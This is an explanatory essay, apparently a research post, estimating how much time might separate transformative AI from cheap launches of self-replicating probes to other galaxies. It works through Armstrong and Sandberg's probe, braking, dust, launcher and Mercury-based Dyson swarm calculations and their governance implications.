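# How much time would separate transformative AI from cheap launches to other galaxies

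## What the window is, and what opens and closes it

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can stop at its destination, build copies of itself from local material and send them on. The mathematician John von Neumann developed the theory of self-copying machines, and the physicist Frank Tipler later used it in an argument about extraterrestrial life. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that such probes remove the main cost of exploring a galaxy, since each star system supplies the material for the next generation.

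Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, extended the idea from stars to other galaxies. They were studying why we see no aliens if civilizations can cross between galaxies so easily. To pose that puzzle, they had to work out whether humanity could make the crossing. They concluded that the project could begin within decades of people developing self-copying machines and full automation, which they expected in "the next few millennia".

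Progress in artificial intelligence has since led some writers to predict much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two" after a large population of superhuman AI agents takes over invention. In *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, Olson expects someone to "push a button" and start the expansion late this century. Olson is predicting when the launch will happen, whereas Cotra is predicting when the spacecraft will be invented.

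Such dates matter because distance makes later enforcement hard. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so news of a broken rule there would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and any response would take at least as long again. Rules about who can send probes and what the probes can do may therefore have to come before the launch. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay on an online forum, JordanStone (2025) warns that if many independent actors spread over the stars without very effective governance, one of them will almost inevitably cause a disaster big enough to end a galactic civilization. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also want international agreements on space well in advance.

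The window is the time people would have to reach such agreements. It opens when transformative AI arrives and closes when many actors could each launch self-replicating probes that nobody can call back.

### What opens it

Transformative AI is AI that can do most research and, through robots, most physical work, so that progress speeds up many times over. These two abilities may arrive at different times. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with AI that can replace human researchers, and think it more likely than not that such AI would bring a century of technological progress within a decade. In what they call the industrial explosion, robots build robots and factories build factories, so a shortage of human workers no longer limits output. They expect this to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

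The window opens only once AI can do both cognitive and physical work. An estimate that starts when AI automates AI research, as Epoch AI interprets Cotra's claim, will count more years to the same launch than one that starts when robots can do the physical work. Two estimates can therefore differ solely because they start counting at different points.

### Probes, swarms and doubling times

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, the part that does the copying, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rockets and other equipment. Their model replicator has a mass of 30 grams, but a probe that carries it at half the speed of light and then brakes with a fission rocket has a mass of 35 tonnes, nearly all of it for braking. They would accelerate the probe with a fixed launcher at home, powered by a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and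 capture much of its light.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that all human energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They calculate that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would raise humanity's energy supply more than a billionfold.

Nobody could build a swarm on that scale by ordinary construction. The proposals all rely on machines that make more machines, so that the stock grows exponentially at a pace set by its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. In an example from a reader's comment under JordanStone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a colony starts with a million tonnes of equipment, or 10^9 kilograms, and has to grow to roughly the mass of Mercury, about 10^23 kilograms. Growing by that factor of 10^14 takes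 between 46 and 47 doublings. The colony gets there in just under four years if it doubles every month, and in about 46 years if it doubles every year. Starting ten times larger would save only three or four doublings, so the doubling time matters far more than the size of the first investment. The last doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together, so the project looks small until shortly before it is finished. The commenter leaves out physical limits such as getting rid of waste heat, any of which could lengthen the doubling time as the colony grows.

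The number of possible targets is finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe that leaves now can never reach the more distant galaxies. The galaxies it could still reach make up the reachable universe, and their number depends on the probe's speed. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 116 million for probes that set off at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse give about 10 billion. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a galaxy, since the lower figures are based on the density of bright ones.

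### Three events that could close it

In the phrase "many actors could launch", an actor is a state, a company or any other group that can decide on a launch by itself. "Many" means too many to settle the matter by direct bargaining, as two or three great powers might. "Could" means could launch cheaply: a launch costs a small share of one actor's yearly output, say one percent, so the actor can pay for it without partners and without giving up much else. A project that took a nation's entire output for a decade would be possible but not cheap, and few would attempt it.

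Even so, writers on the subject have different closing events in mind, and it helps to give each a name.

*First launch* is the moment when anyone sends off a probe that nobody can recall. It takes only one actor, and one that cares enough may launch even if it isn't cheap. Whether a probe can be recalled depends on how fast it and any pursuer travel. If a probe leaves at half the speed of light and a pursuer follows a year later at 99%, the pursuer catches up about a year after setting out. If the probe flies at 99% and the pursuer at 99.9%, the chase takes some 110 years. A radio message would gain on the probe faster, but it only helps if the builders gave the probe a receiver and designed it to obey. A pursuer also has to know where to look, and Armstrong and Sandberg describe groups that escape because the others learn their direction too late. A slow first launch might not close the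 window if a faster rival is watching.

*Broad access* is the point at which many actors could each launch cheaply to at least one galaxy. This ends the window as defined above, because after it a rule holds only if every actor follows it or someone can stop those who don't.

*Full reach* is the ability to launch at every reachable galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" calculates what this would take. In its most demanding case, a finished Dyson swarm would have to power the launches for six hours.

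Their figures also show that broad access and full reach can be far apart. Each 35-tonne probe carries 4.87 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy at half the speed of light. They assume two probes per galaxy, in case dust destroys one, and a launcher that wastes half its power, so reaching one galaxy takes about 2 × 10^21 joules. That is three to four years of the world's present energy use, taking the 0.01% figure at face value. Reaching all 116 million galaxies within range at that speed would take about 400 million years of present use.

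Under the one percent standard, an actor would need around 350 times the energy the world uses today to launch cheaply at a single galaxy. That is about 3.5% of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Ten such actors would need more than a third of that sunlight, so broad access probably requires collectors in space, though far fewer than a complete swarm. To launch cheaply at every galaxy, one actor would need roughly 0.2% of everything the Sun emits, and would have to collect more sunlight than that to cover losses. Going from one galaxy to all of them requires 27 doublings of the actor's energy, which would take a little over two years at one month per doubling, or 27 years at one year per doubling. These figures leave out the launcher, which may be harder to build than the energy supply.

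The three events also don't have to come in this order. A first mover, an actor that starts building before its rivals, might reach every galaxy while nobody else can launch at one, so full reach would precede broad access. First launch could come early, from a group willing to spend far more than one percent, or long after broad access, if those able to launch see no reason to. The date of one event is therefore little help in estimating the others without assumptions about who is growing, how fast, and what they want.

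### The four parts of its length

Before access becomes broad, someone has to develop the technology, grow an industry large enough to use it, and build the energy supply. The capability also has to spread from the first actor to others. These four stages overlap. Robots can lay out solar collectors while researchers are still testing replicators, and rivals can copy a design before its inventors have used it. Adding up four separate estimates therefore gives too long a window. Each stage has a different kind of evidence, and the quality varies widely.

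Development time is the least studied of the four. Epoch AI complain that people have thought a lot about how good AI might become but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. They propose picking one technology, such as interstellar self-replicating probes, specifying the number and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long those workers would need to develop it. They could name only one public example of such work, by Damon Binder, which deals with energy production after the arrival of human-level AI.

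There is more work in exploratory engineering, the study of designs that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. It has had successes. Epoch AI cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. They admit that they chose their examples to make the point. Tsiolkovsky's equation also showed only that rockets could reach those speeds, not how long it would take to build one that did. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that checking their own designs against physics is far easier than saying when anyone could build them. Current hardware and expert forecasts offer some check on the dates, though most forecasters have never faced a world in which AI does the research.

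Estimates of how fast industry could grow come from economic models, the construction times of real factories, and comparisons with organisms that copy themselves. They give doubling times from years down to weeks, and Epoch AI cites Binder's solar design for the estimate of weeks. As the Mercury example shows, that range alone changes the wait from a few years to several generations. Growth models are good at showing how a result depends on the doubling time, but much less useful for determining which doubling time is right.

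Engineering calculations are most useful for the energy supply, because the mass of Mercury, the output of the Sun and the energy needed to lift a kilogram off a planet are all known, and an author can vary the other assumptions to see how the result changes. But the calculations assume working machines, so they cover building time and leave out the years of invention before it. How much of the building time counts towards the window also depends on which event closes it, since full reach needs a substantial part of a Dyson swarm and broad access needs a far smaller part.

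How launch capability spreads from the first actor to others depends on choices as much as on technology. The evidence consists of strategic arguments and race models, which are simplified games between rivals with assumed gains and losses. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the capability to spread by itself, because as the energy available to a whole civilization grows, even small groups come closer to being able to launch alone. They mention space enthusiasts and some religious groups as likely candidates. By contrast, *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that an actor that gained control of the Sun's energy first could use it to deny interstellar travel to everyone else. Broad access would then never arrive, and the window as defined would stay open permanently, even if the controlling actor had already launched its own probes.

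## What it takes to launch a probe to another galaxy

Nobody has designed an intergalactic probe in detail, so Armstrong and Sandberg reason from what physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to imitate anything in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task a person can. Bacteria and trees copy themselves, so the first assumption implies that people could build machines that do the same. The second implies that machines could build on any scale, given enough time and energy. Armstrong and Sandberg then combine several designs: a replicator, a rocket to stop it, spares in case some probes hit dust, a launcher and a power supply.

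They think the plan is robust because most of its steps have a substitute. For example, if dust is worse than they expect, the probes could carry shields. But shields add mass, and a little extra mass at the destination can require much more at launch.

### The replicator

The energy needed for the whole project rises in proportion to the replicator's mass, which varies enormously between designs. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a design for a molecular assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, with a mass of about 4 × 10^-18 kilograms, but they note that there is no known engineering route to it. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-replicating probe has a 500-tonne replicator that takes 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper bound because Freitas assumed very little new technology beyond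 basic AI and fusion power.

"Eternity in Six Hours" bases its own figure of 30 grams on a comparison with living things. The smallest acorn weighs about one gram, and the paper describes it as "a solar powered machine that constructs a giant factory". The 30 grams would have to include the AI and the manipulator arms. The blueprints would add very little, since a gram of storage as dense as DNA could hold more than a third of the paper's estimate for all the data in the world.

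An acorn has an easier task than the replicator, because it grows in soil, with air and water around it, whereas a replicator on an asteroid would have to refine its own metals and make its own electronics. The computer may be the hardest part to shrink. Extrapolating current trends, the Initiative for Interstellar Studies (i4is) expects a probe payload with the computing power of a human brain to have a mass of dozens to hundreds of tonnes in 2050–2060. A human brain is far lighter, at about 1.4 kilograms, but that is still nearly fifty times as much as the whole replicator.

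A replicator could perhaps land with a simple controller and build a larger mind from local material. Nobody has published a 30-gram design that does this. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg asked for better designs of self-replicating installations and called NASA's classic lunar factory study "ancient by now".

### Stopping at the other end

Braking takes up nearly all the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probe, because a rocket has to slow its unburnt fuel as well as its payload. The fuel it needs therefore grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose. The relativistic rocket equation gives the starting mass, m₀:

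m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (w/c)]

Here m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed the rocket has to lose, w is its exhaust speed and c is the speed of light. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, accounts for relativity.

The exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that turns into useful energy, through the formula w/c = √(2η − η²). Splitting uranium-235 turns about 0.092% of its mass into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket uses 90% of this energy and that fuel makes up 95% of the rocket, which gives an η of 0.000787 and an exhaust speed of 3.97% of the speed of light. If the probe has to slow down by half the speed of light, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass is exp(artanh(0.5)/0.0397) ≈ exp(13.8), or roughly a million. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a 31-tonne probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35 tonnes.

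The same method gives an exhaust speed of 8.43% of the speed of light for fusion. A fusion probe could brake from 80% of the speed of light with a launch mass of 13.6 tonnes, rounded up to 15. Antimatter exhaust, at 56.7% of the speed of light, allows a probe to brake from 99% with a launch mass of only 3.2 kilograms, rounded up to 5.

They also consider a probe with almost no rocket. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so a probe sent to the edge of its range could arrive nearly at rest after an extremely long trip. They assume it has a mass of one kilogram, including some fuel for steering.

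Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their claim to be conservative may be weakest on fission efficiency. The formula for w gives the maximum exhaust speed, which requires all the energy to go into pushing the exhaust in one direction. An ordinary reactor produces heat instead. Armstrong and Sandberg need an exhaust speed of 11,900 kilometres per second, but according to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026), a rocket that heats its propellant with a reactor can expel it at no more than about 10 kilometres per second, because hotter propellant would melt the engine.

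A fission-fragment rocket, which nobody has built, could avoid the problem by letting the pieces of the split atoms fly straight out of the engine. According to *The Fission Fragment Rocket Engine for Mars Fast Transit* (2023), these pieces travel at up to 5% of the speed of light, but nearly all of them escape only if the fuel is no more than a few microns thick. The online post *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass* reports Oliver Habryka's view that such a rocket should be feasible and could reach 3% to 5% of the speed of light.

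Even a small drop in exhaust speed would greatly increase the fuel needed. By the same post's calculation, halving the exhaust speed from about 4% of the speed of light to 2% raises the fuel for a one-kilogram payload from about a thousand tonnes to a billion tonnes. If the rocket used 50% of the fission energy instead of 90%, the 31-tonne probe would grow to about 3,500 tonnes.

The engine also has to shrink as the probe slows, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe feeds its own machinery into the exhaust until only the replicator remains. By their equation, the probe is still moving at 29% of the speed of light when 50 kilograms are left, which is roughly how much uranium-235 a bare sphere needs to sustain a chain reaction. Reflectors and clever geometry can reduce that amount, but the probe is still moving at 14% of the speed of light when one kilogram is left. If the smallest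 workable engine had a mass of one tonne and had to last until the probe stopped, the launch mass would be about a million tonnes.

Existing fission-fragment designs are far from this. In a scenario that *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* calls "rather optimistic", such a rocket takes about a thousand years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, averaging 0.4% of the speed of light. It uses a few tens of tonnes of fuel, about as much as the 35-tonne probe carries.

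Fusion has a similar problem. *The optimisation of low-acceleration interstellar relativistic rocket trajectories using genetic algorithms* (2017) gives a fusion rocket an exhaust speed of 10,000 kilometres per second, about 40% of Armstrong and Sandberg's value. At that exhaust speed, the mass of their probe would have to rise from 13.6 tonnes to six billion tonnes for it to brake from 80% of the speed of light, but only to about 430 tonnes for it to brake from 50%. A weaker engine would therefore still allow slower launches, but more distant galaxies would be out of reach.

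Armstrong and Sandberg left out magnetic sails, which could make all of this much easier. A magnetic sail is a large superconducting loop whose magnetic field pushes against the thin gas between the stars, so the probe can slow down without burning fuel. Sandberg told Muehlhauser about a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin, which implies that a probe at 99% of the speed of light could slow to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. The gas between galaxies is too thin for this, so the probe would have to do most of its braking near its destination.

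The engineering of magnetic sails is far from settled. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017) calls the requirements "daunting", with currents of about a million amperes and fewer than one particle of gas per cubic centimetre to push against. The drag also weakens as the probe slows. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) concludes that magnetic sails suit missions that don't need to enter orbit, because the final braking takes so long. A replicator has to land, so it would still need a rocket. But if the sail could slow it to 1% of the speed of light, the rocket equation implies that fuel would add less than a third to the mass that has to arrive.

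### The six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg multiply the kinetic energy of one probe by the number of probes, then calculate how long a complete Dyson swarm would need to supply the total. The fusion case takes the longest. About 762 million galaxies are within range at 80% of the speed of light, so sending two probes to each requires 1.52 billion probes. Each has a kinetic energy of 8.99 × 10^20 joules, for a total of 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The launcher wastes half its power, which doubles the energy needed to 2.74 × 10^30 joules. The swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power, or 1.27 × 10^26 watts. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, the six hours in their title.

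| Braking method | Launch speed | Probe mass | Number of probes | Kinetic energy of each | Time to supply the energy, 30 g replicator | Time to supply the energy, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 t | 231 million | 4.87 × 10^20 J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 t | 1.52 billion | 8.99 × 10^20 J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.74 × 10^18 J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
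| No rocket | 0.99c | 1 kg | 165 billion | 5.47 × 10^17 J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The preprint contains two errors that could confuse readers who check these figures. It lists the kinetic energy of the one-kilogram probe as 5.47 × 10^18 joules, which is ten times too high, although its total for all the probes is correct. Its text also gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but its table of distances shows 4.09 gigaparsecs, a thousand times farther. A parsec is about 3.26 light-years.

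The antimatter row also rests on a large unstated assumption, that a factory could turn half its power supply directly into antimatter. Apart from the usual 50% loss, the row includes only the energy in the fuel's own mass.

The last column of the table is for a 500-tonne replicator, which is nearly 17 million times as massive as the 30-gram version, so the energy and time rise by the same factor. With fission, fuel would run out before time became a problem. Each probe would have a mass of 583 million tonnes, mostly uranium, and the whole fleet would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains.

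Sandberg told Muehlhauser that with 500-tonne replicators, a fusion reactor 45% less efficient would stretch the launch to a billion years. He seems to have meant a 45% drop in exhaust speed, which gives about half a billion years by their equation, while a 45% drop in energy gives only about one million years. With the small replicator, he thought it "practically irrelevant" whether the launch took six hours or 15 years.

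The heavier replicator takes 17 million times as much energy to launch, but this lengthens the window by only 24 doublings of the energy supply. While growth continues, that means a delay of two years if the supply doubles every month, or 24 years if it doubles every year. Growth has to stop when a swarm captures all the Sun's light, but a launch to a single galaxy needs far less energy than such a swarm can supply. Even with 500-tonne replicators and fission rockets, a complete swarm would supply enough energy in a little over four minutes.

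An actor with a heavy replicator could also save much of the launch energy by sending it more slowly. To brake from 10% of the speed of light, a fission rocket needs a launch mass only 12.5 times the mass that arrives. A 500-tonne replicator would then require a probe of about 6,300 tonnes, with a kinetic energy of 2.8 × 10^21 joules, only about six times that of the 35-tonne probe in the fission row. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's model of cosmic expansion, a probe at this speed could reach about 750,000 galaxies, compared with 116 million at half the speed of light.

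Magnetic sails would have a similar effect at higher speeds. If a 500-tonne replicator needed another 500 tonnes of sail and rocket, launching it all at half the speed of light would take 29 times as much energy as launching the 35-tonne probe. The time in the fission row would fall from 938 years to about 14 hours. Nobody knows whether a sail that light would work, but the example shows how much of the launch energy goes into carrying fuel for stopping.

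A slow launch may be enough to settle other galaxies. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-copying probes that spread between galaxies at 10% of the speed of light or faster. Probes that started spreading at 10% 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would have filled half the universe by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had produced them. The model's only inputs are how often civilizations release such probes, how fast the probes spread, and when they begin. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) explains that Kipping kept the model simple because each added input makes the results harder to interpret. A reader's comment below the article objects that papers of this kind can't show whether anyone could build a working probe from real materials. Kipping's result shows how far slow probes could spread if they work, but it doesn't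 test Armstrong and Sandberg's engineering.

Slow probes are also easier to catch. A probe travelling at 10% of the speed of light would take about 25 million years to reach Andromeda, so a pursuer at nearly the speed of light could leave 22 million years later and still get there first. Others would therefore have the most time to catch the probes that are cheapest to launch, if they know where those probes are going.

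### The launcher

Armstrong and Sandberg discuss the launcher only briefly. They assume a coilgun, a long track of electromagnets that pulls the probe forward without touching it, and expect it to convert at least half its energy into the probe's motion. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that existing railguns reach a few kilometres per second but are probably useless for relativistic launches, because the projectile rubs against the rails and wears them away. A coilgun avoids this friction. Its main limits are how quickly the coils can switch, how strongly the probe can be magnetized before it saturates, and the coils' electrical resistance.

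The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the probe can withstand. For a constant acceleration a, measured on board, the track must be (γ − 1)c²/a long, where c is the speed of light and γ is the relativistic factor, 1.155 at half the speed of light. At 1,000 times Earth's gravity, the track would be 9.5 astronomical units (9.5 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun), roughly the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A 35-tonne probe would spend 4.9 hours on it and absorb an average of 2.8 × 10^16 watts. At Earth's own gravity, the power falls to 2.8 × 10^13 watts, but the track grows to 9,500 astronomical units, more than 300 times the distance to Neptune, and the launch takes about 200 days. Newton's formula, which ignores relativity, gives shorter tracks of 7.7 and 7,700 astronomical units.

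The lower figure for power agrees with *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018), which puts the power needed to accelerate a rocket of several tonnes to relativistic speed at terawatts or tens of terawatts. The total energy is the same for both tracks. An actor with little power could use a longer launcher with gentler acceleration, and an actor with a large swarm could build a shorter launcher, though neither launcher would be easy to hide.

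The swarm could supply the energy for the whole fleet in six hours, but launching the fleet would take longer. A fusion probe that accelerates to 80% of the speed of light at 1,000 times Earth's gravity needs a track of 41 astronomical units and spends 11.3 hours on it. A single launcher firing one probe every second would need 48 years to send all 1.52 billion. Sending them all in six hours would require more than 70,000 launches per second, and a straight track can only point in one direction at a time. Full reach therefore requires either an enormous number of launchers or decades of firing after the swarm is ready, while broad access requires only that each actor can use one launcher.

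A laser on a fixed base might remove the need for a track by pushing a reflective sail attached to the probe. Experimenters have already pushed sails this way on a small scale. Sandberg saw problems with the method, because the sail would heat up, as no mirror reflects perfectly, and the beam would spread with distance and lose energy to the probe's motion. He thought a long line of thin lenses floating in space might keep the beam narrow, and that lasers could prove the most effective way to launch. But he and Armstrong developed these ideas after writing their paper, and he said they still needed a full write-up and simulations.

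A more recent idea is to use pulsars, the fast-spinning remnants of exploded stars. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) proposes that an electrically charged probe could in principle draw on a pulsar's energy to accelerate, and that self-replicating probes work best if they are light. The nearest known pulsars are hundreds of light-years away, so a civilization would have to cross interstellar space before it could use one. Pulsars could therefore help later probes but couldn't make the first launch happen sooner.

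### Dust

At the speeds in the table, hitting even a microscopic grain can be disastrous. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive and repair damage from an impact of up to 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of 1.46 billionths of a gram carries that much energy. They don't shield the probes but send spares, and calculate how many with the formula

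R = exp(dAρ)

where R is the number of probes they have to launch for one to arrive on average, d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For a front of one square centimetre and the farthest galaxies within range, they get 30.7 and round it up to 40. A more exact value for the parsec gives about 34. At the two lower speeds, they find that R is below 2 and send two probes.

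The paper says 40 probes would "guarantee" that one arrives, but R is only the number needed for one to arrive on average. By the paper's formula, dust has about a 30% chance of destroying all 40 probes on their way to the farthest galaxies. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 150 probes. Most galaxies are closer, so 40 is more than enough for many of them.

The frontal area of one square centimetre is also optimistic. With a cross-section that small, 35 tonnes of uranium would form a needle about 18 kilometres long. Armstrong and Sandberg say the probe could unfold into a working rocket for the braking phase, but Sandberg later acknowledged that a very long probe starts to get hit from the side. Widening the front to ten centimetres square would reduce the length to about 180 metres but make a collision a hundred times more likely.

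The physics of the impacts is uncertain. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), nobody can accelerate dust grains to these speeds in a laboratory, and no theory describes how they would damage a solid target. A grain might behave like a drop of plasma, and protection might require a thick, heavy shield. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) calculates that on a trip to the nearest star system, dust would make many craters in a spacecraft and melt parts of its surface.

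Large craft are easier to shield than small ones. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) describes how a large craft could send a cloud of fine particles ahead to destroy incoming grains. The only realistic approach it finds for very light probes is to make them narrow and launch a great many, much as Armstrong and Sandberg do. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* estimates that a shield for a probe of about one gram could have a mass of hundreds of grams or more. If a 30-gram replicator needed a comparable shield while it braked, the rocket would have to slow the shield too, and the launch mass would rise in proportion.

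The amount of dust matters far more for reaching the farthest galaxies than for reaching nearer ones. Armstrong and Sandberg write that ten times as many large grains would make it "problematic" to reach anything beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes Andromeda and the Milky Way. But their formula implies that probes could still go much farther. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that a single probe could typically travel 1,194 megaparsecs, and that probes could cross the local supercluster, which is 33 megaparsecs wide, even with 36 times as much dust. Ten times as much dust would reduce the typical distance to about 119 megaparsecs, and Andromeda is less than one megaparsec away. For the farthest galaxies, however, R would rise from 34 to about 2 × 10^15.

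Every probe launched from the solar system has to pass through some of the Milky Way's dust. Sandberg estimated that this dust could be up to a few million times denser than the dust between galaxies, which would cut the typical distance a probe travels before a fatal collision to about 1,000 parsecs. Most of the dust lies in a disk and thins out over about 120 parsecs (400 light-years) above and below the central plane. A probe on its way to Andromeda would leave the disk at an angle of about 22 degrees and cross the equivalent of some 330 parsecs of dense dust. On these figures, about seven in ten probes would get out. If large grains were ten times more common, it would take about 28 launches to get one probe out, which is expensive but possible. Sending probes 10,000 parsecs along the disk would take about 22,000 launches per survivor, even on Sandberg's figures.

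Armstrong and Sandberg concede that dust "may" make it unfeasible to launch at the whole universe directly from the Sun. They propose launching instead from a few staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy. They say this wouldn't add much time "on a cosmic scale", but it could greatly lengthen the period in which people might still act. A probe bound for a staging point three kiloparsecs away would need almost 20,000 years at half the speed of light, or about 9,900 years at 99%. It would then have to find material, copy itself and build its own power supply and launcher. If staging points were needed, launches to the whole universe would begin at least ten thousand years after the Dyson swarm at home was finished.

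The first launch wouldn't have to wait that long. A probe sent to a staging point can already replicate itself, and it can carry instructions to launch others when it arrives. If nobody can catch it, sending it also commits people to the launches that follow. With staging points, people therefore have less time to make rules than the date of full reach suggests. They would gain time only if they could overtake the probe. If it travelled at half the speed of light, a pursuer at 99% of the speed of light could leave up to 9,700 years later and still reach the staging point first.

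## How long a Dyson swarm would take to build

Armstrong and Sandberg would power their launches with a complete Dyson swarm made from Mercury. They calculate that machines could take the whole planet apart in 31 years. Others have since adjusted or disputed this calculation.

### Taking Mercury apart

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines on Mercury use solar power to throw rock into space, where a factory turns it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to the machines, which can then throw more rock. The calculation has five inputs:

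- The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as useful power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest covers breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and losses.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning a load of rock into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.

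On these assumptions, Mercury would be fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The last loads of rock would then take five years to process, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

The build time starts only once the panels and an automated mine are working on Mercury. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) explains why getting that far would be hard. Entering orbit around Mercury takes a change of speed of 12.58 kilometres per second, compared with 2.83 for Mars, and Mercury has no atmosphere to slow a lander. Its surface temperature ranges from −170°C to 449°C. The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo was planned to take seven years and nine planetary flybys to reach Mercury.

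Older estimates are far longer. According to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), construction would probably take much more than 1,000 years. But that discussion starts from Freeman Dyson's original proposal, which uses a planet the size of Jupiter. Dyson estimated that rearranging such a planet would take 800 years of the Sun's energy output. Pulling all of Mercury's material apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules, or 79 minutes of the Sun's output. Dyson also assumed growth of about 1% a year, which means doubling every 70 years. The choice of planet and the growth rate account for most of the disagreement.

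### What sets the pace

The five years in the calculation are the processing lag between lifting raw material and having a working collector made from it, not the doubling time. The machines keep lifting rock throughout, so by the time one load becomes a collector, many others have already been lifted.

Armstrong and Sandberg don't publish a formula for the growth rate, but their inputs imply one:

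r = k × exp(−rL)

Here r is the growth rate of the power supply, L is the lag, and k is what the growth rate would be without the lag. The exponential appears because the collectors that switch on today are made from rock that the machines lifted L years ago, when they had less power.

The value of k follows from how long each kilogram of rock takes to return the energy used on it. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, a tenth of the energy used, so the total is 90 megajoules. Half the kilogram becomes collector, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, and delivers about 384 watts. It therefore produces 90 megajoules in 2.7 days. This is its energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce the energy used to build it. A year contains about 134 such periods, so k is about 134 per year.

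With a lag of five years, r is 0.98 per year, so the power supply doubles every eight and a half months. Growing from the first 3 gigawatts to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. The table also gives results for shorter lags.

| Processing lag | Doubling time | Mercury gone after | Swarm complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 34 years | 39 years |
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 years | 11 years |
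| 3 months | 25 days | 3.5 years | 3.7 years |

These times come from a simplified calculation using Armstrong and Sandberg's inputs, not from their simulation. The 34 years is close to their 31, and part of the difference may be because lifting gets easier as the planet shrinks. The formula also leaves out the slow first cycles, which add nearly two years at the longest lag and very little at the others.

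Changing the other inputs has less effect than shortening the lag from five years to one. At the five-year lag, starting with ten square kilometres of panels instead of one saves a little over two years. If every kilogram took ten times as much energy, dismantling Mercury would take 57 years. If the collectors were ten times lighter, the machines could lift enough material for a full swarm in 23 years.

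An early critique put the energy payback time much longer. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports that the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, calculated that recovering the energy spent on dismantling Mercury would take 174 years. Recovering Mercury's binding energy in that time would mean collecting less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's finished swarm would produce that much energy in about four hours.

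With no lag, the payback time would be the only limit on growth, and the 55 doublings would take about 104 days. Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished analysis inspired Armstrong and Sandberg's, claimed that dismantling Mercury would take 11 days. In *SPACE*, a message to a mailing list, Bradbury (1999) admits that this requires machines that double their mass as fast as nanotechnology might allow. He also assumed collectors of about one kilogram per square metre, and thought the speed was limited by how thin the collectors can be and how long it takes to position them on the far side of the Sun. Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun, so if collectors had to spread out along its orbit before they could deliver power, the lag could hardly be much shorter than the three months in the table. The commenter who calculated that monthly doubling would consume Mercury in about four years was effectively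 assuming a lag of four months.

Existing factories offer some evidence that manufacturing could be fast. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, compares industrial machines by how long they take to produce their own mass in products. A machine that rolls steel plate or makes thin pipe takes two days. A finished part would need to pass through about five machines, for a total of 12 to 20 days. That total includes shaping the metal but not mining, refining or transport to the right orbit.

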